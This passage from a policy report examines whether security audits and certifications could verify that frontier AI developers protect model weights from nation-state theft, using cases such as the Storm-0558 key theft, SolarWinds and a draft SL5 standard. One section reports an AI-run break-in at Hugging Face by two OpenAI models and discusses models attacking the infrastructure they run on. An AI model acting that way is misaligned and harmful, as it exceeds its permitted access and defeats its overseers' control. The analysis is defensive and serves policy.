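Other problems arose because SP 800-171 does not specify how many failed logins to allow. One contractor locked an account after three failures, then allowed three more every 25 minutes, so an attacker could make more than 170 guesses a day indefinitely. The inspector general accepted five other contractors' limits because those contractors had assessed the risk, but recommended a fixed limit of three attempts for everyone. The department's chief information officer rejected this, arguing that federal rules prohibited the stricter requirement. An undated page from the DoD Office of Inspector General lists two of the report's recommendations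 as open, including one addressed to the chief information officer.

The officials who managed the contracts often relied on paperwork. A Navy lawyer thought one contractor's self-certification was sufficient oversight. An official at the Missile Defense Agency believed two contractors were fully compliant because they had written plans to address their weaknesses.

The sample was small and wasn't random, so it doesn't show what share of the 12,075 contractors had similar gaps. But it is fairly strong evidence that self-attestation can hide basic failures, because the inspectors found them by testing systems that officials had taken on trust.

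### Health care bodies and their risk analyses

The US health privacy law, HIPAA, requires hospitals, insurers and other organisations to protect patients' information. The HHS Office for Civil Rights' *2016-2017 HIPAA Audits Industry Report* (2020) describes audits of 166 of these organisations and 41 of their contractors. The office chose them at random from pools covering different types of organisation, which makes this a better sample than the defence one. The office audited 63 of the 166, and all 41 contractors, on two security requirements.

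The first requirement is a risk analysis, in which the organisation works out where it holds electronic health information and what could go wrong. The second is risk management, in which it puts measures in place to reduce those risks to a reasonable level. Each organisation had ten business days to submit its documents, and the auditors rated them from 1 (compliant) to 5 (no evidence of a serious attempt).

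| Requirement | Organisations audited | Rated 1 or 2 | Rated 3 (minimal efforts) | Rated 4 (negligible efforts) | Rated 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk analysis | 63 health care bodies | 9 | 20 | 21 | 13 |
| Risk analysis | 41 contractors | 7 | 16 | 12 | 6 |
| Risk management | 63 health care bodies | 4 | 15 | 28 | 16 |
| Risk management | 41 contractors | 5 | 8 | 21 | 7 |

Only 9 of the 104 organisations largely met the requirement to manage their risks. Some sent irrelevant documents, such as a description of a patient's prescription coverage. Others sent template policy manuals with no sign that anyone had adapted or used them. Many had paid outside firms to do or manage the risk analysis, and those firms often fell short too.

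Scope was a problem here too. Some organisations submitted a risk analysis they had prepared for a different government programme. It covered only certified health record systems and left out patient information stored elsewhere. An audit of an AI developer's products can similarly leave out its research clusters.

These were reviews of documents, so the ratings are an imperfect guide to actual security. Twenty of the 56 organisations that responded to the draft findings on risk analysis said they had misunderstood either the law or the request for documents. Some of them may have been more secure than their files suggested. An organisation with excellent files could also have received a good rating without anyone testing its systems.

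### A test shop with planted flaws

Both studies compare an organisation's claims with an auditor's judgement, which could be wrong. In *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry*, Rahaman, Wang and Yao (2020) avoided this problem by building a system whose flaws they already knew.

The major card brands require shops that handle card data to meet a security standard called PCI DSS. The largest merchants need an on-site audit, but most rely on a questionnaire and a quarterly remote scan by a commercial firm. The researchers set up an online shop with 35 deliberate vulnerabilities, 29 of which were within the scope of a remote scan. They then signed up for six scanning services, four of them approved by the card industry's security council, and followed the same procedure with each:

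1. The service scanned the shop with every flaw in place.
2. The researchers fixed only what the service required them to fix.
3. The service scanned the shop again and certified it.
4. The researchers counted the flaws that remained.

| Service | List price | Approved by the council? | Flaws detected, of 29 | Flaws left when certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner 1 | $2,995 a year | Yes | 17 | 18 |
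| Scanner 2 | $2,190 a year | Yes | 21 | 7 |
| Scanner 3 | $67 a month | No | 7 | 25 |
| Scanner 4 | $495 a year | Yes | 17 | 18 |
| Scanner 5 | $250 a year | Yes | 16 | 15 |
| Scanner 6 | $59 a quarter | No | 16 | 20 |

All six scanners certified the shop while it still had major vulnerabilities. None detected that it sent sensitive information, such as login details, over an unencrypted connection, and none found the two planted flaws that let an attacker insert database commands through a login form. Price did not reliably indicate quality, since Scanner 4 used Scanner 1's technology and cost about a sixth as much.

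Some of these flaws are hard to detect from outside, and the services sent the shop tens of thousands of requests trying to find them. Certifying the shop after finding a serious flaw is harder to excuse. All six services noticed that the shop's database was open to the internet, which the council's guidelines treat as an automatic failure, but four of them didn't require a fix.

Rahaman and colleagues then ran 17 light-touch tests on 1,203 real websites that take card payments. They found that 86% of the sites had at least one flaw that should have prevented certification, and 43% had two or more. The 86% figure probably overstates the danger, because the most common flaw takes some effort to exploit. That flaw, found on 63% of sites, was loading scripts from other websites without checking that nobody had tampered with them. More serious flaws were rarer. About 9% of sites ran remote-access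 software with known vulnerabilities, and 5% left a database port open to the internet. The researchers also assumed, without confirming it, that most of the sites had passed a scan.

A SOC 2 or CMMC assessment is much more thorough than one of these scans, and the study didn't cover on-site audits, so we can infer little from it about how a skilled assessor with access to staff and logs would perform. It does show how little automation can check from outside. A scanner can verify the answers to only 31 of the 340 questions in the most comprehensive self-assessment questionnaire for merchants.

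The method may be more useful to a government than the results. The card industry's council already uses test systems with known flaws to decide which scanning firms to approve, and it told Rahaman and colleagues that it keeps changing these systems so that firms can't learn the answers. This isn't a complete solution, because the four approved services had presumably passed such a test. But a regulator could test assessors of model-weight security in a similar way, for example by asking a developer to put an unregistered dummy copy of the weights on a research machine and seeing whether the assessor finds it.

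### Who chooses and pays the assessor

A company that wants an ISO 27001 certificate, a SOC 2 report or a FedRAMP assessment usually chooses and pays its own assessor. An assessor that fails too many clients may lose business to a more lenient competitor. Accreditation bodies can forbid obvious conflicts of interest, and Illinois forbids fees that depend on the audit's result, but the client can still hire a different assessor next year.

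In eWeek's *Security Experts* in 2007, the technology chief of WhiteHat Security, an approved scanning firm, said that some customers wanted to argue about how severe a flaw was because they needed to pass. He said his firm sent them to another vendor that it thought would pass them.

In March 2026, ProPublica reported a much more consequential case involving GCC High, a Microsoft cloud service for sensitive government work. The report draws on internal FedRAMP documents and interviews with seven current and former government employees and contractors. Microsoft's assessor was Coalfire and later Kratos. The Justice Department did its own evaluation and adopted the service in early 2020, and the application for GCC High reached FedRAMP that April.

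FedRAMP's reviewers wanted diagrams showing where a Microsoft cloud service encrypts and decrypts data as it moves between servers. They suggested that Microsoft start with email. By their account, the review dragged on for most of five years and they never received enough detail even for email. An internal report in late 2024 said reviewers had a "lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture". FedRAMP authorised the service anyway, with a warning to agencies, largely because it was already in use across the government.

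The assessors apparently had similar doubts. A former reviewer told ProPublica that in 2020 both firms admitted privately that it was "difficult to impossible" to get the information they needed from Microsoft. FedRAMP had encouraged assessors to report such concerns confidentially if they were unwilling to raise them with the client or put them in the official report. The government probably learned things this way that it would not have learned otherwise, but an agency that read only the official report might have missed the assessor's most important reservation.

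Those involved dispute parts of this or defend their conduct. Microsoft said it had provided "comprehensive documentation" and fixed problems where possible, and one of its officials said the problem was that no standard existed for the diagrams. Kratos stands by its official assessment and its recommendation of the service. Coalfire did not answer ProPublica's questions. The General Services Administration, which runs FedRAMP, said the programme has strengthened its oversight since 2020, but did not answer questions about GCC High.

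The government approved GCC High without being able to tell whether it was secure, though none of this proves that it was insecure. A regulator of frontier models could easily end up in the same position, because millions of people and several government agencies may already depend on a model by the time an audit raises doubts about its developer's security.

An assessor also depends on the client's honesty. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced the indictment of a former employee of the consulting firm Accenture. The indictment alleges that she misled agencies about the security of a cloud platform and its compliance with FedRAMP's standards. She has pleaded not guilty. Accenture, which faces no charges, said it had reported the matter to the government itself.

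### The allegations against Delve

The GCC High dispute was about whether assessors had enough evidence. Delve is a start-up whose software helps companies obtain SOC 2 reports and ISO 27001 certificates, and the allegations against it are that much of the evidence for them was fake.

DeepDelver (2026) alleges in *Delve* that the compliance company Delve gave customers invented evidence to adopt, including minutes of board meetings that never took place. Delve also allegedly wrote the auditors' conclusions itself and sent nearly all its recent customers to two audit firms that approved them without real checks. DeepDelver, who is anonymous and claims to work for one of Delve's customers, says that their employer could publish a web page listing its security measures before it had done any of the work. Part of the evidence is a leaked spreadsheet with links to draft audit reports. *The Delve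 Scandal*, a post by Captain Compliance, another compliance company, says that 494 SOC 2 reports were analysed.

Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal* reports that Delve disputes the claims and attributes the similarities between reports to standard industry templates. Infinity Compliance reported that Delve's chief executive called the allegations "falsified" and "AI-generated". Templates could plausibly explain the similar wording, since many start-ups run on the same cloud services and have much the same controls. But they wouldn't explain why conclusions existed before an auditor had examined the company, if that allegation is true.

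The customer's own account also shows how little some buyers care about the contents of their compliance documents. DeepDelver says that staff didn't have time to rewrite policies they knew were inaccurate, so the employer adopted them anyway. Delve first asked for $15,000 for SOC 2, then cut the price to $6,000 and added ISO 27001 and a 200-hour penetration test. Even if all $6,000 had gone to the test, it would have paid for the work at only $30 an hour. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warns that companies that relied on flawed certificates may face liability themselves.

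A large frontier developer would probably hire a better-known auditor, so the Delve case is weak evidence about the reports that OpenAI or Anthropic hold. It is more relevant to how governments write their rules. If a law accepted any SOC 2 report as proof of security, a developer could comply by buying the cheapest one. Legislators would need to specify who may perform the audit, and someone would have to check a sample of the auditors' work.

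### Would breach records settle the question?

Ideally, we would judge audits by whether the companies that pass them suffer fewer thefts, but RAND found that public data do not show which security regime gives the best protection. Individual cases don't help much either. Rahaman and colleagues mention that the retailer Target lost the details of 40 million payment cards in 2013 despite being marked as PCI compliant, but one breach doesn't show how many others the standard prevented.

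Comparing certified with uncertified companies is an obvious approach, but it can easily mislead, because careful companies are more likely to seek a certificate in the first place. Suppose there are 500 careful companies, each with a 2% chance of a breach in a year, and 500 careless ones, each with a 10% chance. The certificate itself has no effect. If 400 of the careful companies and 100 of the careless ones obtain it, the expected results are:

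| Group | Careful companies | Careless companies | Expected breaches | Breach rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certified | 400 | 100 | 8 + 10 = 18 | 3.6% |
| Uncertified | 100 | 400 | 2 + 40 = 42 | 8.4% |

If careful companies are more likely to get certified and less likely to be breached, certified companies could have less than half the breach rate of uncertified ones even if certification did nothing to prevent breaches. A study could adjust for size and industry, but carefulness is much harder to measure.

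Other biases have the opposite effect and make certification look less effective than it is. Companies with valuable data are more likely both to seek certification and to attract attackers. A certified company may also monitor its systems better and so discover breaches that another company would miss. A simple comparison of breach rates could therefore overstate or understate the benefit of certification.

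The payment card rules allow a fairer test of whether audits help. Merchants with more than six million transactions a year must have an on-site audit, while some smaller ones don't need one. Merchants just above and just below that threshold should be otherwise similar, so a lower breach rate among those just above it would suggest that the audit helps. Researchers would need reliable breach records for both groups and enough merchants near the threshold.

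A government can't use breach statistics to choose which audit to require of frontier AI developers, because there are perhaps a dozen such developers and a state's theft of model weights would probably not appear in the public record. It will have to judge each audit regime by what the assessors examine and how often they find problems planted to test them.

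## What do these audits miss when the attacker is a nation-state?

An assessor who found every planted flaw could still give a good report to a company that a foreign intelligence service could steal from, because states have methods that lists of controls leave out or that an assessor can't observe. RAND wrote in 2024 that off-the-shelf products and standard industry principles could not defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state.

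States work on a scale that companies rarely plan for. US spy agencies ran 231 cyber operations in 2011, and an FBI director has implied that China employs more than 175,000 hackers. States can also attack for much less than the price of their tools suggests. An unreported flaw in a popular browser might cost $500,000 to buy or develop, but a state that already has one pays very little to use it again.

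### How an old consumer key opened government email

The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel that investigated major cyber incidents, documented the theft of a Microsoft signing key in unusual detail in its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). A cloud provider uses a signing key to issue tokens, which show that a user has already logged in. Anyone who steals the key can make their own tokens.

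In May and June 2023, a group with ties to the Chinese government used such a key to read the mailboxes of 22 organisations and more than 500 people. They included the US Commerce Secretary and the US ambassador to China. Microsoft calls the group Storm-0558. It downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. Several faults made this possible:

- Microsoft created the key in 2016 for consumer accounts and meant to retire it in March 2021, but didn't.
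- Staff replaced consumer keys by hand. After this process led to a major outage, Microsoft stopped replacing them altogether in 2021, and it had no automatic alert about the age of active keys.
- Storm-0558 got hold of the key. Microsoft investigated 46 hypotheses and, by the end of the review, still didn't know how or when.
- A software flaw let tokens signed with the consumer key open the mailboxes of businesses and government agencies, which should have accepted only keys from a separate system.
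- Microsoft had no means of recognising a forged token. The State Department noticed the intrusion, using an alert it had written itself for a log that Microsoft supplied only to customers on a premium plan.

Exchange Online, the email service involved, had an ISO 27001 certificate, SOC 2 reports and, for the government version, a FedRAMP authorisation. In a better audit, the assessor could probably have caught the old key by asking for a list of active signing keys and their ages, without knowing anything about Storm-0558. SP 800-53 has a control on managing keys, but it lets the organisation set its own rules for creating, storing and destroying them. The assessor would also have needed to look at the consumer system, which an audit of a service for government customers could easily leave out.

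The flaw that let a consumer key open government mailboxes was harder to find, because Microsoft didn't know about it either. Someone could have exposed it by presenting a consumer token to a business mailbox, but they would have had to think of that test.

The Cyber Safety Review Board concluded that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. It also found that government compliance rules didn't consistently require sound practice. It recommended changes to FedRAMP and SP 800-53, including letting FedRAMP hold a special review of an approved service after an especially serious incident. It also recommended that CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, check every year which protections each major cloud provider uses and publish the results, naming any company that refuses to answer. Joyce (2024), a member of the panel, writes in *Cyber Safety Review Board*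 that he has since seen significant effort by Microsoft to improve its basic security.

### Why every control can pass while the system fails

An attacker who knows an audit's scope can target the systems it left out. Storm-0558 had been inside Microsoft's corporate network once before, in 2021. Microsoft believes that the group first compromised the device of an engineer at Affirmed Networks, a company Microsoft was about to buy. After the purchase, Microsoft gave the engineer a corporate login, and the compromised device was connected to its network. An audit of Microsoft before the purchase would have had no reason to examine that device. A frontier developer takes on the same risk when it buys a start-up or brings in contractors. The Cyber Safety Review Board recommends that large companies look for existing intruders in any business they acquire.

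An intelligence service can also wait longer than the interval between audits. If Storm-0558 took the key during the 2021 intrusion, as Microsoft suspects but can't show, it held the key for about two years before the attack that exposed the theft. Two annual audits could have taken place in that time. The automated checks in FedRAMP 20x would help if an intruder changed a setting, but not if the intruder only copied a key.

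Records of the theft might have helped, but Microsoft didn't have them. It usually kept the relevant mailbox logs for 30 days, so the start date of the 2023 intrusion is uncertain. An assessor who checked those logs against a 30-day policy would have recorded a pass. The Cyber Safety Review Board wants providers to log all access to their signing keys and keep those logs while the key is active and for at least two years after.

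A list of controls mostly reflects attacks that someone has already seen and documented. According to RAND, states have sometimes used new kinds of attack for years or decades before anyone else discovered them. But the Microsoft case shows that standards can also be slow to include known defenses, which is less excusable. Google has linked at least one entity tied to Storm-0558 to a 2009 campaign against Google and dozens of other companies, in which the attackers also targeted login systems. Google then redesigned its login systems, and it now records most tokens in a database when it issues them so that it can reject any it didn't issue. One or more major cloud providers already used each protection the Board recommended, yet in 2024 the Board still had to ask NIST to add them to SP 800-53.

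Assessors usually grade controls one at a time, but attackers combine weaknesses. RAND's benchmarks call for two layers of defence around a model's weights at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. If the layers are independent and a thief has a 30% chance of defeating each one, the chance of defeating them all is 9% at SL3 (0.3 × 0.3), 0.8% at SL4 and less than 0.01% at SL5.

Now suppose that all the layers rely on one login system, and that the thief has a 5% chance of taking it over. With four layers, the chance of theft becomes

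0.05 + 0.95 × 0.3⁴ ≈ 0.058,

or about seven times as high as before. Adding another four layers would only reduce it to 5.0%. An assessor could test all eight, correctly report that each one works, and miss the weakness that matters most. Microsoft's signing key was this kind of shared dependency, since it could open essentially any Exchange Online account.

### Suppliers that customers have to trust

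In 2020, Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR, hid malicious code in updates to Orion, network management software from the American company SolarWinds. Up to 18,000 customers installed the updates. The SVR then broke further into the networks of a much smaller group, including nine federal agencies.

The intruders altered SolarWinds' program while the company was building it, so the updates had the company's genuine digital signature. A customer that checked signatures and installed updates promptly, as assessors like to see, would have received the malicious code sooner.

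FedRAMP didn't cover Orion, which customers ran on their own machines, but federal agencies had to apply SP 800-53 to the networks where they installed it. The public record doesn't make clear whether any outside auditor had examined the machines on which SolarWinds built Orion. An audit of the customers could hardly have found the hidden code, but it might have limited the damage. CISA later agreed that a firewall blocking the Orion servers' outgoing internet connections would have neutralised the code, and the moderate and high baselines in SP 800-53 already require organisations to block connections unless they have a reason to allow them.

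To catch the fault where it was introduced, an assessor would have had to examine how SolarWinds turned its source code into a finished program. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues' measures against leading state attackers include one such check, which is to build the program separately in two places and compare the results. This works only if the intruder hasn't altered the source code. RAND gives a similar warning about SLSA, a software integrity standard it includes in SL4. SLSA gives some assurance about how a supplier built a program, but doesn't rule out a supplier that adds malicious code on purpose.

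Frontier developers rely on many suppliers, including chip makers, data centre owners and the volunteers who maintain open-source AI software. Experts told Brass-Gershovich and colleagues that even amateurs could carry out attacks through software suppliers. The experts thought attacks through hardware suppliers were much harder for anyone without money, manufacturing contacts or people on site, all of which a state may have.

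### Staff who pass their background checks

In July 2025, ProPublica reported that Microsoft had for years used engineers in China to help maintain cloud systems for the US Defense Department. The engineers had no direct access, so they gave instructions to staff with US security clearances, known as digital escorts, who entered the commands. Many escorts lacked the technical skill to tell whether a command was harmful. Nobody has shown that China exploited the arrangement. Microsoft said within days that it had ended the practice for the Defense Department.

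These systems had passed some of the strictest reviews for unclassified cloud services, including FedRAMP High and the department's own authorisation. Microsoft said it had disclosed the use of escorts. ProPublica later reported that a security plan Microsoft had given the department described escorted access but didn't mention engineers in China.

A better audit would very likely have caught this. SP 800-53 already requires someone with suitable technical competence to supervise maintenance workers who lack the necessary authorisation. An assessor could have picked ten commands from the log and asked the escorts who entered them what each one did. The assessor could also have asked where the people who decide on the commands work, and which government could pressure them.

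It is much harder to audit for an employee who has passed every check and later takes a bribe, or whose family a foreign service has threatened. Background checks cover a person's past. An assessor can confirm that the company did them, but cannot confirm that none of the people checked works for a foreign state. RAND cites a Defense Department study of employees convicted of taking information, which found that people had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest in almost 40% of cases. A programme for reporting concerns is therefore worthwhile, but in most cases colleagues apparently noticed nothing.

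For SL4, RAND suggests a programme like the one for people who handle US nuclear weapons, with help from counterintelligence agencies if possible. A company can't provide that help because it has no access to classified information about whom a foreign service is trying to recruit. *AI Security Priorities* argues more broadly that AI companies face threats from states that no company can deal with alone. It calls on governments to share classified intelligence with the companies and to develop vetting suited to people with access to sensitive AI systems.

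### Attacks on hardware and buildings

FedRAMP and ISO 27001 assessors check the guards, locks and visitor records at a data centre. They give much less attention to whether a spy could read the signals that equipment gives off or tamper with a component before delivery. SP 800-53 has a control on leaking signals, but none of NIST's three general baselines includes it. Leaving it out is reasonable for most businesses, since hardly anyone would go to such trouble to steal their data. Even the experts who advised RAND disagreed sharply about how feasible some of these attacks are.

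For model weights, the gap is more serious because AI chips have to hold the weights in usable form. RAND wants someone to audit the code in all hardware at SL4, and it named graphics processors and network cards as particularly large gaps. It also noted that the confidential computing available on graphics processors in 2024 didn't protect against physical attacks. A developer could therefore turn the feature on, truthfully tell an assessor so, and still be vulnerable to someone with physical access to the machine.

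The table compares all nine of RAND's attack categories with the FedRAMP High baseline and Annex A of ISO 27001. The ratings are the author's reading of the two sets of controls, not a published mapping, and another reader could reasonably rate several categories differently. "Addressed" means that the standard has controls against the main methods in that category, not that the controls would stop a state.

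| RAND's category | FedRAMP High | ISO 27001 | What a state might still use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | Partly addressed | Partly addressed | Flaws that nobody has reported |
| Compromising existing credentials | Addressed | Addressed | Logins stolen from people or systems outside the scope |
| Undermining the access control system itself | Partly addressed | Partly addressed | A stolen signing key, or a weakness planted in a security product |
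| Bypassing that system altogether | Addressed | Partly addressed | A copy of the weights that nobody included in the audit |
| AI-specific attacks | Not addressed | Not addressed | Imitating or reconstructing a model from its answers |
| Nontrivial access to data or networks | Partly addressed | Partly addressed | Signals that leak from equipment |
| Unauthorised physical access | Partly addressed | Partly addressed | Tampering with hardware, or an armed break-in |
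| Supply chain attacks | Partly addressed | Partly addressed | A genuine update that an intruder has altered |
| Human intelligence | Partly addressed | Partly addressed | Employees who pass screening and are then bribed or threatened |

The two columns make the audits look more alike than they are. FedRAMP High requires its controls, whereas a company with an ISO 27001 certificate may have left out some controls or accepted the risk. The rating for AI-specific attacks is also slightly harsh, because ordinary patching covers known flaws in AI software.

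RAND's security levels (SLs) give a rough idea of how far these baselines go. SL3 includes the 110 requirements of SP 800-171 and those of CMMC Level 3, alongside many other measures. SL4 adds about 40 more, one of which is to implement the controls in FedRAMP High, though RAND doesn't think a company needs the formal certification. SL5 calls for protection equivalent to what the US government requires for its most sensitive classified information.

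### Know-how that an audit of storage can't find

Even a perfect audit of every machine that holds model weights would leave out the methods used to make them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extend RAND's framework to "algorithmic insights", the techniques and design knowledge that improve AI systems. They cite an estimate that, from 2012 to 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of language model performance about every eight months. A rival that stole eight months' worth of this progress could in principle train an equally good model with half the computing power, and reuse the methods for the next one.

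Weights are huge files that a company can keep on a few servers. An important method may fit into a few sentences, and it might exist in code, a slide deck, chat messages and the memory of everyone who worked on it. A limit on outgoing data can delay the theft of a two-terabyte file by weeks, but it doesn't stop a researcher from describing the method in conversation.

One paper, which drew on the advice of 20 experts, identifies 44 attack vectors. Six are new and specific to know-how, including former employees, people who draw information out of staff in conversation, and people who look over a researcher's shoulder. An internal coding assistant can also leak secrets within the company if it has read code that its user isn't allowed to see.

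The five insight security levels (ISL1 to ISL5) correspond to the same classes of attacker as RAND's levels for weights. Each includes the measures for weights at that level and adds others.

| Level | Some of the added measures | Effect on daily work |
|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | Private test versions of models; monitoring on important devices | Minimal |
| ISL2 | Sharing sensitive research only with teams that need it; exit procedures for leavers | Small |
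| ISL3 | Labels on sensitive documents; a list of who may know about each project; no personal devices for AI research | Noticeable |
| ISL4 | Separate encryption for each group of secrets; two people present for the most sensitive work; strict travel rules | Changes how the organisation works |
| ISL5 | Work only at approved secure sites; nobody with access to two of the most sensitive groups of secrets; living quarters on site | Severe |

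The main idea is to divide secrets into compartments, so that a bribed or planted employee can reveal only a part. Assessors could check some of this with familiar methods, such as comparing the list of people in a compartment with the accounts that can open its files, or checking that departing employees went through the exit procedure. They can't inspect what people remember, and a record of training on careless talk is weak evidence that employees keep secrets.

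Brass-Gershovich and colleagues accept that a company might reasonably choose different security levels for its weights and its know-how, such as the fourth for weights and the second for know-how. A certificate that gave only one level would hide the difference. The stricter measures would hinder research, because researchers make progress partly by talking to each other. Some experts with a background in ordinary cybersecurity doubted that the advanced physical measures were worth their cost, while most of those from the intelligence community thought them essential against states.

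The laws on frontier developers mostly concern weights, so an audit under them could reasonably leave out know-how. A good result on such an audit would not show that the developer's lead is safe from a foreign competitor.

### States also use ordinary mistakes

Existing audits may still help against states, which often don't need their most advanced methods. Once Microsoft cancelled the stolen key, Storm-0558 almost immediately turned to phishing, or tricking people into giving up their logins. Hardware security keys and multifactor authentication are standard defences against phishing. Experts rated several routes to know-how, including exposed credentials, badly configured systems and former employees, as feasible for every class of attacker, from amateurs to the strongest states. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, these routes succeed mainly because of human and procedural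 failures by the defender.

The Microsoft and SolarWinds cases fit this argument quite well. A working rule for replacing old keys would have made the 2016 key useless by 2023, and a strict firewall would have cut off the code hidden in Orion. Neither defence requires secret knowledge, and an assessor could check both.

Closing the easy routes also makes a state use unreported flaws, which are scarce. Each use risks someone discovering and fixing the flaw, which would ruin it for other operations. Microsoft believes that an earlier disruption of Storm-0558's covert network forced the group to use simpler infrastructure in 2023, which was easier to identify once someone had noticed the intrusion. So making an attack harder can help defenders even when it doesn't prevent the attack.

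How much ordinary controls help depends on how badly the state wants the weights. RAND estimates that the leading cyber powers can each run more than 100 standard operations a year (OC4) but only a handful at the highest priority (OC5). If ordinary controls meant that a theft required a top-priority operation instead of a standard one, states would probably stop targeting many companies. They might still target a frontier developer, since its weights could be among the most valuable things a foreign service could steal. They could also switch to a route that the controls don't cover, such as bribery.

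A clean audit against a good baseline is therefore reasonable evidence that a developer has closed many of the easy routes of attack. Such audits are worth requiring because many organisations turn out not to have done this. But they give a government very little evidence about whether the developer could withstand an operation that a major power had made a priority.

### When AI does the hacking

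RAND's experts assessed what attackers could do in 2024, and RAND warned that the feasibility of some attacks might change substantially. AI has since changed it. *AI Security Priorities* notes that AI helps attackers find flaws and launch or scale up attacks, and that AI-generated code can spread vulnerable software faster. Three of its authors work for Irregular, which sells security testing and audits to AI companies, so they have a commercial interest, as the paper discloses. The AI-run break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 is more direct evidence of this change.

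RAND classifies attackers partly by how many skilled people work on an operation. If AI can supply much of the skill, a criminal with a modest budget may be able to do what used to take a team of ten. The gap between criminals and states will probably narrow fastest in ordinary hacking. AI helps a criminal much less with tapping a telephone network or getting a spy hired, which a state can do with its legal powers and trained agents.

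Deadlines in audit baselines are the most obvious thing to reconsider. RAND's SL2 benchmark gives a company up to 21 days to install security updates on the systems that run its services. Suppose an update reveals a flaw that a skilled person would need three weeks to learn to exploit. A company that takes the full 21 days installs the update just in time. If an AI system needs only one day, the same company is exposed for 20 days, yet an assessor would still record that every update was on schedule. The SL3 limit of seven days for critical updates would still allow six days of exposure.

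Extra layers of defence would also become less effective. In the earlier example, an attacker had a 30% chance of defeating each layer. If AI doubled that to 60%, the chance of getting through four independent layers would rise from 0.8% to 13%, even though an assessor would find the controls unchanged. Even with eight layers, the chance would be 1.7%.

Defenders can also use AI to search their own code for flaws before releasing it and to check far more settings and records than human staff could read. *AI Security Priorities* recommends using AI to write more secure code and to audit systems at scale. Defenders have an advantage here because they can give their AI tools source code and full network access. But they still have to install the fixes, and a large company may take weeks to test an update that an attacker's AI system can study in hours.

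A developer's own models may also become attackers, as two of OpenAI's did at Hugging Face. Experts consulted for *AI Security Priorities* ranked the study of AI systems that attack the infrastructure they run on among the most cost-effective areas of work. Background checks and staff training do nothing to stop a model, which may already have legitimate access to machines close to its own weights. FedRAMP High and ISO 27001 include general controls on what software may do, but they were written mainly with human attackers in mind. A baseline for frontier developers would have to treat the model as a possible attacker as well as an asset to protect, and its deadlines would have to be revised as AI systems get faster at finding and exploiting flaws.

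## Can the protection of model weights be written as a list of checkable controls?

Much of the protection of model weights can be written as checkable controls, but some of the hardest parts depend on numbers nobody has agreed on or on techniques that don't yet work reliably. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a preliminary draft from March 2026, is the best test of this because it tries to turn the highest of RAND's five security levels into specific controls.

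The draft comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit project that brings together security staff from AI companies, data centre operators and former government officials. Its acknowledgements include OpenAI's head of information security and a deputy head at Anthropic, with a note that those thanked don't necessarily endorse all of it. The group wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. It writes in *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* that today's best practice falls short of that level, and that AI will probably be automating AI research before anyone reaches it.

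### How the draft standard works

The draft is an overlay on SP 800-53. For each control, it reprints NIST's text, adds guidance for protecting AI models and sometimes fills in values that NIST leaves blank. The overlay is partial because the task force started with measures that take years to prepare, such as those involving buildings, chips and staff vetting. Later versions will build on Impact Level 6, a demanding Defense Department baseline that incorporates FedRAMP High. The draft does not yet require companies to install security updates quickly.

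A developer that followed the draft would have:

- a network for training and running the protected models, with no connection to the internet or any other outside network;
- "weight enclaves" inside that network, each in a single facility, which contain every system that can read the weights directly;
- a hardware limit on how fast data can leave an enclave, with larger transfers going on encrypted drives;
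- a rule that only tested and cryptographically signed code can run in an enclave;
- AI chips that keep the weights secret even from the computers that control them;
- approval by two people for sensitive actions involving the weights;
- five grades of staff vetting, with only the highest grade allowed into secure areas unescorted;
- shielded rooms with interlocking entrance doors and no wireless devices, based on US government rules for rooms that hold secret intelligence.

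This network can't serve customers over the internet. The draft is mainly for a company whose models do AI research internally. If the company also sold online access to the same model, it would have to keep another copy of the weights outside the network, and a thief would go after that copy. The company decides which of its models are capable enough to need this protection, so an assessor could find no faults in the enclave even if the company's most valuable model ran somewhere else.

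The draft doesn't require an outside assessor. The company's chief security officer or site security manager accredits the site, whereas the US government accredits its own secure rooms. The task force lists as an open question whether private self-certification gives meaningful assurance compared with government accreditation. Lawmakers who adopted the standard would need to answer that question, because the officer who accredits the site may also have chosen its design and defended its budget.

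### Five controls, from text to verdict

The draft has 43 controls and enhancements. It fills in at least one blank in 19 of them, and another 7 have no blanks. In the remaining 17, the company fills in the blanks, although the guidance sometimes narrows the company's choice. The table follows five controls through to an audit. The evidence column is a suggestion, because the draft has no assessment procedures of its own.

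| Control | What it requires | Value the draft sets | Evidence an assessor would want | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dual authorisation, AC-3(2) | Two people authorise certain actions | None; the company lists the actions | The list; a failed attempt by one person to do each action alone; approval logs | Yes or no for each listed action; a judgement on whether the list is complete |
| Approved software only, CM-7(5) | The system blocks every program that isn't on an approved list | None; the company decides how often to review the list | A failed attempt to run a harmless unsigned program; running programs compared with the list | Yes or no on blocking; a judgement on how well the company tested the code |
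| Limit on outbound data, SC-7(10) | The company prevents exfiltration and tests for it | None; no speed and no test frequency | A map of every route out; measured speeds; the size of the smallest usable copy of the weights | Yes or no on the speed; a judgement on whether it is low enough |
| Encryption between sites, SC-29 and SC-8(1) | Diverse encryption devices protect each link | At least two devices in series, from different suppliers, each validated to a named federal standard | The devices, their makers and their validation certificates | Yes or no |
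| Screening of incoming data, AC-4(15) | The system finds and blocks forbidden content | Attempts to poison training data, jailbreaks and adversarial examples | Screening records; results on planted samples | Mostly a judgement |

The encryption control is easy to audit because the draft supplies the values. The assessor counts the devices on each link, checks who made them and looks up their certificates. Two competent assessors should almost always agree. The control may still be insufficient, because the task force is unsure whether anyone can secure a long-distance link against a state, even with several encryption devices in a row.

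Dual authorisation is easy to test, but the list of actions it covers may be incomplete. Suppose the company requires two people to approve copying weights to a drive, but forgets to require the same for changing who can read them. One administrator could then give an accomplice access, and the assessor would still find that every listed action needs two approvals. A government could prevent this by writing a minimum list that covers copying, moving and decrypting weights, changing access rights, and using or replacing the encryption keys. The draft does usefully require at least one of the two people to have the highest grade of vetting.

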